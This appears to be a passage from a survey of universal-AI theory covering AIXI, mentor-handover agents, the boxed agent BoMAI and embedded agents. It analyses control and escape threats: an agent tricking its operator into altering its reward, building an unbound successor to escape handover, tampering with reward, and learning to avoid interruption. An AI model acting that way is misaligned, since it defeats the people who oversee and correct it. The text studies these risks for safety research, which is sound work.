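AIXI's mixture also contains threats like these, but AIXI's value lies between 0 and 1, so an unlikely disaster can reduce it by at most 1. A large L makes the agent take seriously disasters that are much less likely.

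Now let E be any event that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, and let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. There is a constant C, the same for every event, such that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent's own optimising policy never triggers E before a mentor does. Unlike the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one holds with certainty and does not depend on the prior weight of the true environment.

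The protection weakens as an event recurs. The optimising policy may cause the nth occurrence of E only if n log²(n + 1) exceeds L/2^(K(E) + C), where logarithms are base 2. If L is a thousand times the required minimum, only mentors can cause the first 36 occurrences.

### What a large L costs

Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the required L. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, L must be at least 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) times the constant 2^C. The table shows how Ebtekar and Cohen's bounds grow with one mentor, γ = 0.9 and a prior weight of 2^−1000 on the true environment.

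| L | Chance of permanent disaster that triggers a handover | Bound on expected safety handovers | Steps before the performance bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2% | 690,000 | 2 × 10²² |
| 1 million | 2 in a million | 7 billion | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 9 × 10³³ | 9 × 10¹⁹⁰ |

The last column gives the point at which the bound on squared shortfalls drops below one per step. Before then, the bound rules nothing out, because no shortfall can exceed one. Both bounds are upper limits, so the agent might do far better than either.

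But the safety theorem also implies a *lower* limit on how many actions the mentors choose. The theorem applies even to the trivial event that the agent itself takes an action, which has a short description of, say, 10 bits. If L has the minimum value for 100-bit events, the constant C cancels, and the optimising policy can take the nth action only if n log²(n + 1) exceeds 2⁹⁰. Mentors therefore choose every action for about the first 2 × 10²³ steps, which would take more than six billion years at a million steps per second.

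If L is large enough for the theorem to cover complicated catastrophes, the agent is therefore left with almost nothing to do. A smaller L gives it more freedom but covers only simpler events. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments are needed to find out whether some setting is both safe and useful enough for real tasks.

### What the mentor has to provide

The Golden Handcuffs agent cannot distinguish good novelty from bad. If a warehouse robot works out a safe shortcut that no mentor has used, taking it may count as a simple new event, in which case the robot has to wait for a mentor to try it first. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that the rule also blocks any achievement that is simple to describe but requires more skill than the mentors have. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to establish that those mentors are safe.

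The safety theorem assumes that mentors never cause the bad event. This assumption is harder to meet than it sounds because a mentor takes over in whatever situation the agent and the other mentors have created. For example, a careful driver who takes the wheel halfway round a bend may be in a position that careful driving would never have led to.

If the mentors are short programs, E can be the event that the agent takes an action no mentor would ever take, and a large enough L rules this out. This is harder with a human mentor, because a program that predicts what a person would never do could be extremely long. The theorem also covers only events that a program can detect from the agent's history, so it does not cover harm that the agent's actions and observations do not reveal.

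Handing over control may also come too late if the agent has already built a successor that isn't bound to do the same. Nobody can run the agent as defined, because the values in its safety trigger are uncomputable. Cohen and Hutter's restriction to events that a program can detect quickly would make the agent computable, but still very slow.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent with no mentor, since it may be impractical to give every deployed system a human supervisor. The agent can either follow an existing policy or abstain for a reward of 0. Following the policy earns at most 1, but the possible loss is unlimited. The agent experiments only in situations close enough to familiar ones that it can limit this loss. If situations come independently from one fixed distribution, and similar situations give similar rewards, its average regret goes to zero. If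 every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this.

### A mentor in a sealed room

BoMAI, the boxed myopic agent in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), maximizes reward only within the current episode. It also has a mentor. A human operator inside its sealed room reads its messages and gives it rewards, while a separate human mentor takes over for whole episodes with a probability proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn. As with Mentee, this probability goes to zero, and BoMAI eventually gets at least as much reward as its mentor.

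If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are 0. Any power over the outside world would therefore come too late to help BoMAI.

But BoMAI has to learn this, and a false model could fit its experience equally well. In such a model, reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody might alter after leaving the room. BoMAI could then have a reason to trick the operator into having the number changed. Cohen and colleagues therefore give less prior weight to models that use more memory during an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model of this dangerous kind needs extra memory to track the outside world. If so, a severe enough penalty brings the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models as close to 1 as desired.

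The evidence for the assumption is slight. In ten standard test environments for reinforcement learning, successful programs tended to use larger neural networks in larger environments, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim that this settles the matter. The result also holds only in the limit. For the period before BoMAI learns that the outside world cannot help it, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) argues only informally that BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

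## What results about uncomputable agents say about real ones

Nobody can run AIXI, Inq or the Golden Handcuffs agent, but researchers use them to draw conclusions about machines that people could build. Some of these conclusions are much more reliable than others. A theorem about an ideal agent can refute a claim about all capable agents, set a limit on every agent that has a certain guarantee, or suggest how a trained system will behave.

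### Interruption as a counterexample

Orseau and Armstrong's interruption theorem states that an agent can learn every deterministic computable world without coming to resist interruption. If the proof is correct, that ability alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

An uncomputable agent that does not resist interruption is a narrow counterexample, because it does not refute the claim that every agent *people can build* will resist. Q-learning does refute that claim, because it is an ordinary program that becomes optimal in finite-state worlds without learning to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's agent shows that the exception does not depend on the world being small. Neither result shows whether the next system that a company trains will resist.

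### What exploration costs any agent

Cohen and colleagues' theorem on exploration applies to every strongly asymptotically optimal agent, whatever its method of exploring, in environments that do not offer near-maximal reward forever. But no program can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, so the theorem, taken literally, does not apply to any machine that anyone could build.

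The proof still applies when the guarantee covers fewer worlds. Suppose a designer guarantees strong optimality only in worlds with at most 1,000 internal states. The true world has 10 states and contains the lever, which has a 1% chance of causing ruin on each pull. A decoy world where the lever starts giving a reward at pull n + 1 needs 10(n + 1) states to track the number of pulls, plus one for the reward. Decoys up to n = 98 fit within the limit, so an agent that meets the guarantee must pull the lever at least 99 times. It has about a 37% chance of surviving 99 pulls. With a limit of 100 states, it would have to pull 9 times, with a 91% chance of survival.

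The theorem implies that an agent guaranteed to become optimal eventually across a wide range of worlds will explore until it breaks. A designer can reduce this danger only by making the guarantee cover fewer worlds. The theorem does not imply that a robot without such a guarantee will explore until it breaks.

### Predicting what trained systems do about reward

The weakest of the three inferences is the prediction that advanced agents will take control of their own reward. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but for a trained system we have to assume that it pursues reward at all, plans far ahead, and gives significant weight to the model in which its reward depends on what the camera sees. The theory offers no way to find out how much weight a trained network gives that model or how heavily it discounts the future.

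A system's ability to learn doesn't determine how it will behave. Orseau and Armstrong's agent and Kim and Lee's AIQI both become optimal or nearly optimal in very large classes of environments, but Orseau and Armstrong's agent ignores interruptions, while AIQI would probably avoid them. Predicting how a trained system will behave therefore requires evidence that it resembles one ideal agent more than another.

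### The case for studying ideal agents

Leike and Hutter start by asking what would still be difficult with unlimited computing power. Chess and go would become trivial, because a program could search every possible game. Predicting the stock market, driving a car and babysitting would still seem hard. AIXI is a proposed solution to the problem that remains. Its failures are informative because if an agent that plans perfectly still tampers with its reward, a lack of ability can't be the cause and greater ability won't fix it.

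Ebtekar and Cohen add a practical reason. Experiments can show that an agent behaved well under test, but people also need theory to anticipate possible failures and to predict whether a good result will carry over to new situations. Theory about finite-state worlds is a poor guide to agents in general environments. Ebtekar and Cohen also regard AIXI as an idealisation of the bias towards simplicity that large neural networks already have.

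### Do neural networks prefer simple explanations?

Any system that generalises must have some bias from the start. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a function that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to numbers in the same range. It maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0, but 19¹⁶ functions fit these three facts, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible values for 0. A learner that treated all functions alike would therefore learn nothing about the value for 0. Experience with other functions would not help it either, because applying that experience to a new function also requires generalising.

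In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured how likely a small network with random weights is to compute each function that takes a few yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. The probability fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is an estimate of the function's complexity in bits, much as in Solomonoff's prior. With seven inputs there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and a typical one has no description much shorter than 128 bits. By this rule, a function with a 20-bit description is about 2¹⁰⁸ times as likely as a typical one. This bias toward simple functions is strong enough to offset the vastly greater number of complex ones.

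Ebtekar and Cohen cite two further studies from 2024. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a network with random weights that fits its training data usually generalises well if a much narrower network could have produced the data. Lotfi and colleagues used the compressibility of large language models to derive informative limits on their errors on new text. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argued that keeping a network's weights small, as designers commonly do in training, amounts to a very strong preference for functions with short programs.

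This evidence supports a resemblance between how neural networks and Solomonoff's method predict, with some reservations. The networks' bias towards simple functions depends on how they are set up, since Mingard and colleagues found that networks with large initial weights favour complex functions. The functions they studied were also tiny compared with anything a language model computes. Ebtekar and colleagues call the evidence that frontier systems roughly approximate Solomonoff's method preliminary. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, questions whether the method can serve as an ideal for machine learning at all.

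Another difficulty is that what counts as "simple" depends on the reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues address this by measuring a program's length relative to everything the learner can already reach. For someone with an internet connection, a program that produces the text of *Hamlet* can be just a short download command. They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff's method only to the extent that its code contains information about the data. A forecaster with next year's sports results written into its code would do better, but nobody has access to one.

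That answer is good for a predictor, because its data will reveal its mistakes. It is less useful for an agent with a dogmatic prior, which never takes the actions that would prove it wrong. Two systems can also share a bias towards simple explanations and still differ in their goals, in how far ahead they plan and in whether they take account of interruptions. The simplicity argument therefore makes AIXI a better model of how trained systems learn than of how they act.

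### AIXI as the end of a scale

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use AIXI mainly as an upper bound. They place human-level AI, which roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, near the lower end of a scale. Superintelligence, which outperforms groups of tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years, is further along. AIXI is at the far end because by definition it has the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. Extrapolating from today's systems may mislead if later ones are very different, so the bound gives researchers a second way to reason about them.

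Because AIXI is a learning method, Genewein and colleagues compare it with a network design together with its training procedure. They compare a finished language model with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. A specialised system may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but they argue that AIXI must eventually do better as the tests become broader.

Genewein and colleagues also find some support in the theory for current methods. Training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text, and doing this on enough varied data approximates Solomonoff's method. The design of AIXI is then a reason to add search and planning to the predictor. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and they note that today's models remain weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. They compare the theory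 to thermodynamics, which does not specify how to build a modern combustion engine.

### What theorems about the limit leave out

A result about the limit doesn't constrain what an agent does at any particular time. An agent that is strongly optimal in every computable environment could be changed to act at random for its first trillion steps, or about 32 years at a thousand steps per second, then erase its memory and start again. The world it faces after the restart is also a computable environment, because a program for it needs to contain only the rules of the original world and the finite history so far. The changed agent is therefore still strongly optimal.

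So an operator also can't use a proof of eventual good behaviour to decide when to start trusting the agent. The waiting times for the interruptible agent give an idea of how long "eventually" can be.

The objection that these results hold only in the limit does not apply to every theorem. Leike and Hutter recall that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus a multiple of √E. If E is 10,000, the excess is at most some multiple of 100. A dogmatic prior misleads AIXI from the first step. The Golden Handcuffs agent also has bounds for finite times, although they are very loose.

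### What computable versions keep

Even for prediction, no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and works like Lattimore and Hutter's proof about computable agents. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always outputting a bit to which the predictor gave a probability of at most 50%, so the predictor never learns the sequence.

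Forecasters often score such failures by log loss, which is one bit for an outcome the predictor gave a 50% probability and more for a less likely one. After 1,000 bits of the sequence, the predictor's total loss is at least 1,000 bits, while a program that applies the rule has lost nothing. A weighted average of all computable predictors would avoid this failure, but it is not computable. If one of those predictors has a weight of 2^−100, the average's loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 100 bits on a sequence of any length.

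The sequence on which a predictor fails is about as complex as the predictor, so a large neural network may never encounter the one on which it fails. The computation required is a more immediate obstacle. There are about two trillion programs of up to 40 bits, and each additional bit doubles the number. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations of AIXI improve with more computing power, but that steady gains require very rapidly growing amounts of it.

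The best-known practical attempt to approximate AIXI is MC-AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011. It replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of much simpler models, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. It also samples possible futures instead of considering all of them. The same program learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a partly hidden version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules.

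MC-AIXI shows that AIXI's design can produce a working general learner, at least in small worlds. But MC-AIXI's models predict only from recent bits. If a screen shows a door code once and the agent needs it after those bits have dropped out, none of the models can use the code, whereas AIXI's mixture includes programs that remember it. Theorems about all computable environments therefore do not carry over to MC-AIXI. Genewein and colleagues also say that universal AI theory is arguably not the main force behind modern AI.

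### Agents inside the world they model

AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so none of those environments contains AIXI itself or another agent like it. A real machine, however, may share its environment with copies of itself.

The most direct repair is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this agent Joint AIXI and consider a trivial world where the reward always equals the last action, 0 or 1. They prove that for some series of actions Joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule. AIXI's ordinary mixture learns it whatever the actions are, because it takes them as given and doesn't predict them. In Joint AIXI, hypotheses also gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the actions, so an opponent who chose the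 actions could keep misleading it.

The misleading actions have to be uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose them. Rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1 solves part of the problem. Joint AIXI's predictions then become accurate in every deterministic environment, even if an opponent chooses the actions. It is an open question whether a similar result holds in environments with randomness.

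Reflective oracles, which gave Self-AIXI and AIQI their grain of truth, provide a more fundamental fix by randomizing some of their answers. For example, a program could ask such an oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one-half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers yes with probability one-half. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one-half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

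An AIXI that has a reflective oracle and considers all worlds whose programs can use it is no harder to compute than those worlds. Its hypotheses can include worlds that contain agents like itself, so it no longer has to treat its own actions as if an opponent chose them. At least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate the agent with ever better guesses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach but point out that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would deal with improving its own program.

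*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops the separation between agent and environment. Its agents consider whole universes, each of which is a single program that produces both the agent's actions and its observations. The framework can use a reflective oracle or a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which answers queries about the agent's own universal mixture.

| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
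|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | How likely is a given program to output 1? | How likely is the next bit under the universal mixture? |
| Programs that never finish | It may assign their missing probability arbitrarily | It leaves them out |
| Priors | Agents may have different ones | All agents share one |
| Planning | Can cover an endless future | Covers a limited number of steps |

An agent that belongs to the universe it predicts can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 1. An agent that considers its choice unrelated to the other's always expects a higher payoff from defecting. If it instead expects the other to make the same choice as it does with probability q, its expected payoff is 0.6q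 from cooperating and 1 − 0.8q from defecting, so it cooperates when q is above about 71%.

The same link between choice and evidence can make bad priors worse. A dogmatic AIXI expects to be punished for departing from its policy. An embedded agent can expect this too, and can also believe that departing would *reveal* that it lives in a universe with low rewards.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also settles a dispute about Self-AIXI by showing that Catt and colleagues' assumption about the agent's shortfall fails for Solomonoff mixtures. The paper's agents avoid the assumption by planning further ahead as time passes. But they still depend on sharing one oracle whose answers are guaranteed in advance to be consistent, and real systems have no such oracle.

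Like many foundation models, these agents predict actions and observations in a single stream, which makes them closer to current AI than AIXI is in that respect. But foundation models learn by small adjustments to their weights over many separate episodes, while these agents do exact Bayesian updating over one long life. A practical version of these agents would probably also lack the true universe among its hypotheses, and how much of the theory's benefit it would keep is an open question.

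The repair may create a problem for interruption. An embedded agent that plans only a few steps ahead evaluates what happens after those steps by predicting its own behaviour from its history. If that history includes actions an operator forced on it, the agent will expect more of them and would probably learn to avoid interruption, as AIQI would.
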